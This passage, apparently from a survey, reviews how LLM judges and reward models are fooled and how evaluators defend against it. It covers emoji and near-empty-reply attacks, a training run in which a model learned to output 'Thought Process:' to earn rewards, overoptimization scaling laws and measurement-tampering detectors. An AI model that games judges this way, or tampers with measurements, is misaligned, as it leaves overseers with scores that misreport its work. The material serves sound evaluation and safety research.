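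Other results were more moderate. A comparison of four attacks on five judges found average success rates of 50 to 68 percent for open models and 27 to 44 percent for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In a test of ten safety judges, inserting emojis into harmful text reduced detection by 12 percent on average, although one judge's detection rate fell from 71.9 to 3.5 percent. The survey can make the problem look worse than the original experiments do. It reports false acceptance rates of 80 to 90 percent for near-empty replies and lists Claude 4 among the affected models, but on the first dataset in the original paper, Claude 4 accepted no such reply more than 4.1 percent of the time.

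*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that no model family was robust throughout and that the wording of the judge's prompt had a large effect. Al Masoud and colleagues put this effect at up to 40 percentage points. Evidence that a judge resists attacks therefore applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. A hash can show that an evaluator used exactly that combination.

Someone can also introduce errors before the evaluation begins. According to the survey, altering 1 percent of a judge's training data tripled an attacker's score. In another experiment, small changes to the written scoring criteria reduced a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9 percent, though the judge still did well on the usual validation questions. Independent reviewers rated the altered criteria higher than the originals. If an evaluator approved and hashed such criteria, every later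 check would confirm that the judge had used them.

Most of the survey's experiments used models that developers have since replaced. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and three models from the GLM family. They also tested Jev, a judge that generates no text but returns probabilities for questions its user defines in advance. In their main task, the judges decided whether to block harmful requests. An attacker in this task wants a harmful text to look harmless, the reverse of making a poor answer look good.

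Direct instructions to the judge and requests that included their own justification got past at most 6 percent of any system's blocks. But adding only a question about why someone might make the harmful request got past 56 percent of GPT-6 Astra's blocks and 54 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 9 percent of Jev's. Li and colleagues point out that letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake. The addition may have made the request less harmful, in which case Q changed along with J.

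Li and colleagues also ran a search that adapted to each judge's responses. It succeeded on 11 of 50 requests (22 percent) against GPT-6 Astra, well above the 6 percent ceiling for the simple attacks, and on 5 of 50 against Jev. The difference between the two judges could be due to chance. Tamber and colleagues warn that testing with a small search budget can make a model look more robust than it is.

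These figures suggest that current judges are much better at ignoring direct instructions than the GPT-4 generation was, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. Li and colleagues tested judges that classify requests, tool results and emails, not judges that grade answers for quality, so their results do not show whether a constant reply could still top a benchmark that uses a 2026 judge.

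### Defences when the judge is in use

Besides retraining a judge to resist known attacks, evaluators can change how they use an existing one. Raina and colleagues concluded that using pairwise comparison instead of absolute scoring is an effective defence against the most threatening attacks. Comparing all 16 summaries of a passage in both orders takes 240 calls to the judge, while absolute scoring takes 16. They tested attacks on pairwise comparison only with their small FlanT5-xl judge, so the evidence for this defence is narrow. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto both use pairwise comparison, and the constant reply still scored highly on both. Pairwise comparison makes an attack harder only if the judge actually compares the answers, and that reply disrupted the comparison.

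Another defence is to filter out unusual text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a nonsensical phrase tends to raise it. Raina and colleagues scored each text a of n tokens by the average −(1/n) log P(a) and flagged texts above a threshold. They reported F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged texts that were attacks.

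These scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the test texts contained an attack phrase, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. In the weakest case, the filter caught 98.8 percent of the attacks, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 85 percent of the unaltered texts. In the best case, it caught 85.1 percent of the attacks and flagged about 23 percent of the unaltered texts. If one answer in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4 percent of the flagged answers would be attacks even in the best case, and the rest would be false alarms that people would have to review.

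Attackers can also write text that such filters do not flag as unusual. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among GPT-4's ordinary answers, so that the filter would not reject any of them. The handwritten reply that had won 76.8 percent of the time still passed the filter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a perplexity check, a filter for instructions and a content-moderation filter on judges such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each let a significant share of attacks through. Combining them helped but did not solve the problem.

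Some chatbot defences make small changes to the input, such as rewording it, to try to break an attack. Raina and colleagues consider this unsuitable for judges because it may alter the fluency or style that the judge is supposed to assess. Rewording the judge's own prompt and keeping the real version secret avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a Llama-3-8B judge, and replies they developed on reworded prompts still won 92.1 percent of the time with the original prompt. A commitment that hides the judge's prompt until after the evaluation may therefore protect less than it seems to.

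Evaluators can also try to separate the answer from the judge's instructions. Li and colleagues put markers around the text that the language-model judges reviewed, which may have helped keep the success rate of direct instructions low. They did not run the same judges without the markers, so the markers' effect is unknown. Jev separates the two more strictly by putting the developer's questions and the text in different fields. When Li and colleagues inserted forged data fields into harmful requests, none of the eight forgeries got past one of Jev's blocks.

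Separation worked less well when the decision depended on overall judgment. In a test on phishing emails, adding a forged verdict from a moderation service led Jev to pass 24 percent of the emails it had flagged, and adding another forged verdict raised this to 29 percent. The forgeries worked when they stated a conclusion about the email but not when they only claimed authority. Even when a judge correctly identifies the text it is supposed to assess, a false statement in that text may still change its decision.

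*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that, for questions with a known answer, removing the question from the prompt so that the judge only compares the reply with the reference answer substantially reduced false acceptances. Asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, and sometimes made the problem worse. Evaluators cannot remove the question in open-ended tasks, where the judge has to decide whether the reply answers it.

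Several judges protect better than one if they make different mistakes. If an attack fooled each of seven judges 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would fool a majority only about 13 percent of the time. If it fooled all of them on the same answers, the majority would do no better than one judge. Al Masoud and colleagues report one experiment in which committees of seven varied models reduced attack success to as little as 10 to 19 percent, which they call the strongest defence the study identified.

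Research on ordinary errors suggests that judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

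With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

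*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat higher figure: ten judges gave as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither paper measured deliberate attacks, but the transfer of phrases between models suggests that judges also share some weaknesses to them. If an evaluator signs the votes of nine judges, readers can confirm that all nine voted for an answer, but they should not count the votes as nine independent opinions.

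### What anyone has proved about a judge's robustness

Experiments can show that known attacks fail, but somebody may find a new one. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger, and such guarantees exist for some text classifiers. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a certificate for a classifier f and a text w. It gives a whole number d such that

f(w′) = f(w) for every text w′ that differs from w in at most d tokens.

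This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the tokens, but it covers only small changes to one text, and each text needs its own certificate. The distance counts replaced tokens in texts of the same length, so the guarantee does not cover a phrase added at the end. It also would not help against the constant reply, which is not a slightly altered version of a good answer.

Other guarantees cover different kinds of change. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies stability when a prompt's wording changes at random but its meaning stays the same, which does not cover wording an attacker chooses deliberately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far the final layer of a reward model can change before the sign of an answer's training signal flips. It tests by experiment, without a proof,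 whether the calculation also predicts stability when noise affects the model's input or all its weights.

None of these methods limits a judge's error over all possible answers. The attacks and defences that Al Masoud and colleagues compare also rest on measured results, such as success rates and accuracy, and not on guarantees of this kind. For a score from 1 to 10, the only bound that holds automatically is the width of the scale:

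|J(x, a) − Q(x, a)| ≤ 9.

Proving a tighter bound would require a definition of Q precise enough to apply to every answer. Evaluators use a learned judge because they lack such a definition.

A robustness certificate avoids this difficulty by comparing the judge's verdicts only with each other. It shows that J's verdict stays the same when the answer changes slightly, not that the verdict on the original answer was right. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer and the certificate gives d = 5, the judge will also accept every version with up to five replaced tokens, including any that are just as wrong.

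## How training and selection find a judge's errors without an attacker

A judge's errors can produce high scores even when nobody is looking for them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a question and the provider keeps the one with the highest score. The judge is accurate on almost all of them, but it badly overrates one answer in 1,000, giving 10 points to text that deserves 1. The chance that at least one such answer is among the candidates is

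1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If every other answer scores below 10, the provider keeps an overrated answer 63 percent of the time.

An evaluator who validated this judge on ordinary answers would find little wrong with it. The judge's average error on those answers is 0.009 points, and a random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing no overrated answer. But on the answers the provider keeps, the average error is about 5.7 points.

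More generally, if a fraction p of ordinary answers is overrated, best-of-n selection keeps an overrated one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. With ten candidates, the probability in the example would be only 1 percent. Average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore reassuring only if overrated answers are much rarer than one in n, which a validation sample of a few hundred answers cannot show.

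An attestation of the kept answer's score would not normally reveal that the provider had discarded 999 others.

### Measuring the gap between score and quality

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimization means optimizing a learned score so far that true quality declines.

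Measuring true quality directly would have required a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues defined it as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. In the notation used so far, a smaller model is the judge J and the gold model stands in for the target quality Q.

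They optimized a language model against each small reward model in two ways, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(a|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer a to question x, and π(a|x) is the probability after optimization, then

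KL = Σₐ π(a|x) log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)],

averaged over questions. It is zero if the two models answer identically. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score R:

R_bon(d) = d (α_bon − β_bon d) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d) for reinforcement learning.

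R is the average gold score after optimization minus the original model's average, so R(0) = 0. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Broadly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. Both can depend on the reward model's size and training data. The second formula does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

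The formulas give the point at which true quality starts to fall. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. When R returns to zero, the optimized model's average score from the gold model is no higher than the original's. The small reward model's score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

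If best-of-n quality peaked at n = 1,000, erasing the whole gain would take about 50 billion candidates, too many to generate in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make overoptimization noticeably worse. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

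The experiment's averages hide what happened on individual questions. In one, the language model had to say what is full of holes but still holds water, and a reward model with 12 million parameters chose among the language model's answers.

| Candidates | Answer kept | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
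| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten candidates, the procedure chose the right answer, a sponge. With 30 it chose a worse answer that scored higher, and with 100 it chose a tornado. The gold score does not fall steadily here, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than the average. The method also has a weakness, because the experiment counts the gold model's scores as true quality even when they are wrong. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge.

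### Why quality can fall and not merely stop rising

Random error alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose J = Q + Z, where Z is noise that is independent of quality, both are normally distributed, and both average zero. Among answers with the score s, the average quality is then

E[Q | J = s] = s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after a taxonomy from 2018. In this model a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selection still helps, and the model cannot explain a decline in quality.

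They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves answers away from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better. The overrated answers in the opening example do the same kind of damage, because their errors are rare and large rather than frequent and small, as noise would be.

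The taxonomy also includes adversarial Goodhart, in which the optimized model deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and cautioned against applying their formulas to models that can. Their language models were from the GPT-3 series, so the warning applies to current models.

### What later work added

Overoptimization also occurs when developers skip the separate reward model, as some now do, and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

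Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that the 2022 experiments had left open, which is how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They proved an upper bound for a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Δ is the gain in average true quality, and σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers. K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a question. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization cannot raise the bound, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better.

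The second term grows very slowly. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling the achievable gain requires raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each reward model, they found the number of candidate answers that gave the highest gold score and plotted that peak against M. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted statistically just as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

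The bound describes when the gain runs out, but not the fall that can follow. To find each peak, Aouad and colleagues also had to consult the gold model, which a developer does not have. A developer can follow the current recommendation to limit the KL divergence in advance, but has to choose the limit without seeing where true quality starts to fall. The experiments used neither human preferences nor actual reinforcement learning, both of which Aouad and colleagues name as next steps.

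### A training run that ended in empty replies

Researchers discovered by accident that near-empty replies fool some judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with an ordinary training run that used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. The small model received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

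During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply, despite a small penalty on it. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. Its entire reply was "Thought Process:" in 94.3 percent of cases, and in another 3 percent it only announced that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90 percent of these replies as correct.

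No one had designed these replies, unlike the constant reply that topped MT-Bench. The training algorithm makes a reply more likely when the judge gives it an above-average reward. If the model sometimes stopped after a stock opening and the judge still accepted the reply, that empty reply could earn rewards more reliably than a real attempt, which might contain a mistake.

This accident led the researchers to run a wider test of ten trivial replies: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The five datasets together contained more than 18,000 questions and covered general knowledge and mathematics from grade school to olympiad level.

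The table gives false positive rates across all five datasets. Every judge's average rate is higher than its rate on the first dataset alone. The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with people, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers calculated it on 500 ordinary answers that five members of the team had graded by hand.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Agreement with people (kappa) |
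|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not given |

GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as an answer on 24.4 percent of the grade-school arithmetic questions and a single blank space on 35.9 percent. The paper's summary figure of up to 35 percent for punctuation seems to refer to the blank space. Claude 4's highest rate also came from a blank space, on harder mathematics.

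Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty replies. Almost all the replies produced in the training run were empty.

A larger judge was not necessarily safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good agreement and fairly low false positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

### What the repaired judge shows about untried replies

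To fix the problem, the researchers started with an existing collection of 160,000 graded answers. They picked 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the task without helping to solve it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the collection and trained new judges on the combined data.

The new 7-billion-parameter judge averaged a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, with a maximum of 2.9 percent for any reply on any dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8 percent, with a maximum of 5.4 percent. The smaller judge agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

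None of the ten test replies appeared in the added training data, so the repair generalized at least from full opening sentences to single punctuation marks, which look quite different.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the added sentences. Other researchers had already trained a judge from the same base model on the original 160,000 answers. Its average false positive rate was 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the base model, so most of the drop came with ordinary training as a grader and a different prompt. The added sentences mainly helped with the worst cases, cutting the highest false positive rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

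The near-zero rates are strong evidence about the ten replies. If a judge accepts a particular reply on none of 5,000 questions, its false positive rate for that reply on similar questions is below about 0.06 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But this bound does not apply to other replies. The researchers chose the ten because they had seen them or similar ones succeed, so the ten are not a random sample of what a model might write.

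The researchers easily found further replies by searching a collection of 1.5 million short sentences and words for close neighbours of three known phrases. GPT-4o accepted one of these replies, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50 percent of the grade-school arithmetic questions. The researchers reported these tests only for GPT-4o, not for the repaired judges. They also suggested studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the result.

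A more demanding test would repeat the original accident by training a new model against the repaired judge and having people read its replies. The paper reports no such run. Until someone does this, we know only that the repaired judge rejects one family of empty replies, and a new model trained against it might learn to produce another family that it accepts.

### Searching for overrated answers and training on them

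Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use this kind of search to repair reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to find answers that a reward model overrates, adds those answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, and then searches again.

The difficulty is recognizing an overrated answer without asking a person. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model. If r₁(x, a) is the score from the model under attack and r₂(x, a) is the score from the other one, the search looks for answers that maximize

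r₁(x, a) − λ r₂(x, a),

provided that r₁ is higher than the average for ordinary answers to the same question. The constant λ is usually greater than 1. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 3 on the first model and −2 on the second earns the search 7 points.

They keep only the answers for which this difference is unusually large. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that the reward model rates above average, treating the ordinary answer as the better one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

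In one experiment, the gold model that defined true quality was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' set-up. An attack succeeded if the target scored an answer above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test questions. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a model in the normal way against the same target, but for three times the optimal length. Its answers met the same criterion on only 1.3 percent of the questions. Ordinary training thus found far fewer serious errors than a deliberate search, at least over that number of steps.

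The search also succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers without any punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. One of the three, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had defined true quality in the other experiment, so a reward model used as a gold standard can evidently have such errors too.

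After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer found successful attacks. Language models could then train against the repaired reward model for three times as many steps as against a conventional one without signs of overoptimization. This is better evidence than results on a fixed list of replies, because the search could adapt to each repaired model and the final test involved real training.

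It still doesn't show that no overrated answers remain. The search depends on the two reward models disagreeing. If both give a poor answer a 3, then with λ = 2 the search loses 3 points for finding it, which steers the search away from errors both models share. In the first experiment, the models differed only in the random order of their training data, which makes shared errors likely. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, also shared many of their mistakes.

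Disagreement was a useful sign only where it was large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 for answers from the search but −0.05 for ordinary answers, so it can help find extreme kinds of bad answers but would be a poor general measure of quality.

### A video score and its correction

Learned metrics outside language modelling have the same problem. Netflix's VMAF estimates how good a compressed video will look by comparing it with the original. It combines several measurements using a model trained on viewers' ratings. Engineers use VMAF to choose compression methods and settings, so any processing that raises the score can look like an improvement.

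Some video processing raises the VMAF score without improving the picture. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites earlier findings that sharpening and a standard contrast adjustment can increase VMAF by 5 to 6 percent. It also cites work in which processing the video before compression cut the data needed for the same VMAF score by 37.91 percent, compared with 4.69 percent from tuning the compression itself. An engineer who compared the two by VMAF alone would choose the processing without intending to cheat, and couldn't tell from the score whether viewers would agree.

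In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021), an automatic search for the best processing settings raised VMAF by up to 218.8 percent. This is an extreme case, because on the usual scale of 0 to 100 only a video that started below about 31 could gain that much. People who compared the videos judged that most of the processing methods had left the picture unchanged or made it worse.

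Netflix's corrected version, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), is meant to disregard improvements from such processing. It helped considerably, but Siniukov and colleagues could still raise its scores by up to 23.6 percent. The 2022 paper reports that NEG withstood the sharpening and contrast method, but that a different procedure involving a common video compression standard raised scores on both versions.

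### Detecting a good reading without a good outcome

An evaluator could try to detect when a good reading is false instead of repairing the metric. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets for testing such detectors, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They were concerned that future AI systems might manipulate several measurements at once to make a failed task look successful.

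In the simplest dataset, a short program describes a vault that initially contains a diamond. Other lines of code try to steal the diamond or protect it. Three measurements then give the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one example, the code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and overwrites the functions that report the other two values, so all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

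Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all the readings are good and the diamond is still there. The other datasets apply the same structure to stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target, to edited texts, and to programs that pass every listed test but may still be wrong.

A detector can learn from a trusted set of simple cases, in which the readings are known to match the outcome. It also receives a larger untrusted set that has readings but not the true outcomes. This resembles an evaluator who can check easy answers by hand but not difficult ones. The measure of success is the probability that the detector gives a random real positive a higher score than a random fake one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

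One of the more successful techniques uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If a program fakes two of the three readings but not the third, the contradiction between them reveals that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the readings, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations to separate the contradictory cases from the trusted ones. They applied the classifier to cases in which all the readings were good, hoping that successful tampering leaves the same traces inside the model as failed tampering.

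On the diamond dataset, four techniques outperformed simple baselines, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a classifier trained on the true outcomes. On the stories, searching for traces of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and some other methods did worse than guessing. On the programs, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and that classifier.

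The program dataset is the closest of the four to a present-day evaluation, because wrong programs commonly pass every test without any tampering. It also lacks the failed attempts that leave strong traces. The language models were small by current standards, at 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the one for this dataset could not even predict the test results very well. Larger models might do better.

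A detector of this kind is also a learned metric, so selection can find its errors too. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the overrated answers in the opening example, so that one in every 20,000 answers is overrated and undetected. The chance that 1,000 candidates include at least one such answer is about 5 percent, down from 63 percent without the detector. With 20,000 candidates, the chance rises to 63 percent again.

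## What evidence can show that a score means what it is said to mean

An evaluator who adds a trained detector to a trained judge has two learned metrics to validate. At some point the evidence has to come from something other than a model's score, such as an expert's reading of an answer, a program that runs, or a later outcome that the score predicted.

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow a classification of such evidence from educational and psychological testing. Suppose a judge reads a model's replies to medical questions and counts the harmful ones, and the developer claims that the model rarely gives harmful medical advice. The three main kinds of evidence would require the following.

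| Kind of evidence | Question | What it demands here |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the evaluation cover all relevant cases? | The questions and the judge's instructions cover every important kind of harm, such as a missing warning as well as a wrong dose |
| Criterion | Do the scores match a trusted standard or predict an outcome? | The verdicts match those of doctors who read the same replies, or predict which replies lead to injuries |
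| Construct | Do the scores reflect the intended quality and nothing else? | The verdicts change when the harm changes, agree with other measures of harm, and do not follow length or a confident tone |

The kind of evidence that matters most depends on the claim. Content evidence, together with evidence that the result holds in the new setting, may be enough for a claim about accuracy on more questions of the same type. A claim about some other measurable result needs criterion evidence. Claims about abstract qualities such as harmfulness or reasoning need construct evidence, which is the hardest to obtain. For example, experts wrote GPQA's graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so a high score supports a claim about answering such questions. A claim about general reasoning also needs evidence that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and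 does not simply reflect memorization.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies a finer list of seven components to language-model judges. One of them, hypothesis validity, requires the scores to support what researchers already know. For instance, inserting a serious error into a good answer should lower that answer's score.

Chen and colleagues find that their judges often missed edits that should have reversed a verdict. They also prove that stability and sensitivity are independent. A judge that never changes its verdict is perfectly stable but completely insensitive, and one that changes it after every edit is the reverse. Averaging the two properties equally gives both useless judges 50 percent, so an evaluator has to report stability and sensitivity separately. Even a single figure for sensitivity can hide a type of edit that a judge misses more often than others. All seven judges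 noticed more often when an edit extended a scientific claim to new situations than when it made the claim more certain, for example by deleting "may", with an average difference of 12 percentage points.

Criterion evidence is also weaker than it looks if surface features predict the trusted labels. In five public sets of paired answers, simple predictors that read only surface form reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure for the human votes in MT-Bench was 67.4 percent. Another set, RewardBench, was designed to remove length as a clue by ensuring that the better answer was never the longer one. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7 percent of pairs. A judge can therefore increase its agreement with people on such a set without assessing quality.

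### Expert agreement on the answers being scored

Evaluators usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with a reference measure on a standard dataset, but the correlation may not hold for other answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets, and no judge was best on all of them. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with one about 19 times larger raised accuracy from 46.3 to 67.8 percent on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, but lowered it slightly, from 77.9 to 76.9 percent, on a set of broader comparisons.

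The most relevant test is therefore to have experts grade a sample of the answers behind the published score, without seeing the judge's verdicts. This also covers cases where a provider kept only the highest-scoring of many candidate answers, because the sample comes from the answers it kept.

An evaluator also needs to measure how well experts agree with one another, because they do not always agree. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 among people and 0.75 for the best judge, so the judge could clearly improve. On a set of technical-support answers, the kappa was only 0.56 among people and 0.62 for the best judge. When human graders agree so little, their verdicts are a poor standard, and the evaluator may first have to define the target quality more precisely.

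### How many answers to re-grade

Suppose a judge has marked 10,000 answers as right or wrong. Experts re-grade 500 of them, drawn at random, and disagree with the judge on 20, or 4 percent. If d̂ is this observed rate, d is the rate across all the answers and n is the sample size, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95 percent confidence,

d ≤ d̂ + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

With n = 500, the square root is about 0.055, so the true rate of disagreement is at most about 9.5 percent. An exact binomial limit is tighter, at about 5.8 percent. If the judge reported 80 percent accuracy, the looser limit puts the true figure between 70.5 and 89.5 percent. Knowing the direction of the disagreements narrows this range. If all 20 were wrong answers that the judge had accepted, the best estimate would be 76 percent.

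A different calculation applies when the evaluator is looking for rare corrupted answers, such as ones that contain text aimed at the judge. If 1 percent of the answers are corrupted, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Finding no corrupted answers in a sample of 300 is good evidence that the corruption rate is below 1 percent. Sampling is less likely to catch manipulation that affects only a few answers. If one answer in 1,000 is corrupted, checking 300 gives a 26 percent chance of finding one, and a 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 checks.

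Both calculations assume that someone draws the sample at random after the answers are final. A provider that knows in advance which 300 answers people will read can make sure those 300 are honest. The sample must also come from all the answers behind the score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Such an audit can find successes that a benchmark missed, but not failures that it counted as successes.

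The calculations also assume that the graders are right. If they overlook a fifth of the corrupted answers, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95 to 91 percent, and the evaluator needs 373 checks to get back to 95. If the graders are wrong on up to 3 percent of all answers, the judge's error rate could be as high as 12.5 percent instead of 9.5.

The judge's own scores can replace only part of the human labelling. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's scores can at best halve the number of human-labelled answers needed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16 percent of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

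### Answers that should fail

An evaluator can test a scorer on worthless answers before using it on any real model. A blank reply, a fixed sentence or a copy of the question should score at the bottom of the scale.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from customers of an airline or a shop. The empty-response agent succeeded on 38 percent of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid changes, and the scorer counted these as solved if the agent left the database unchanged.

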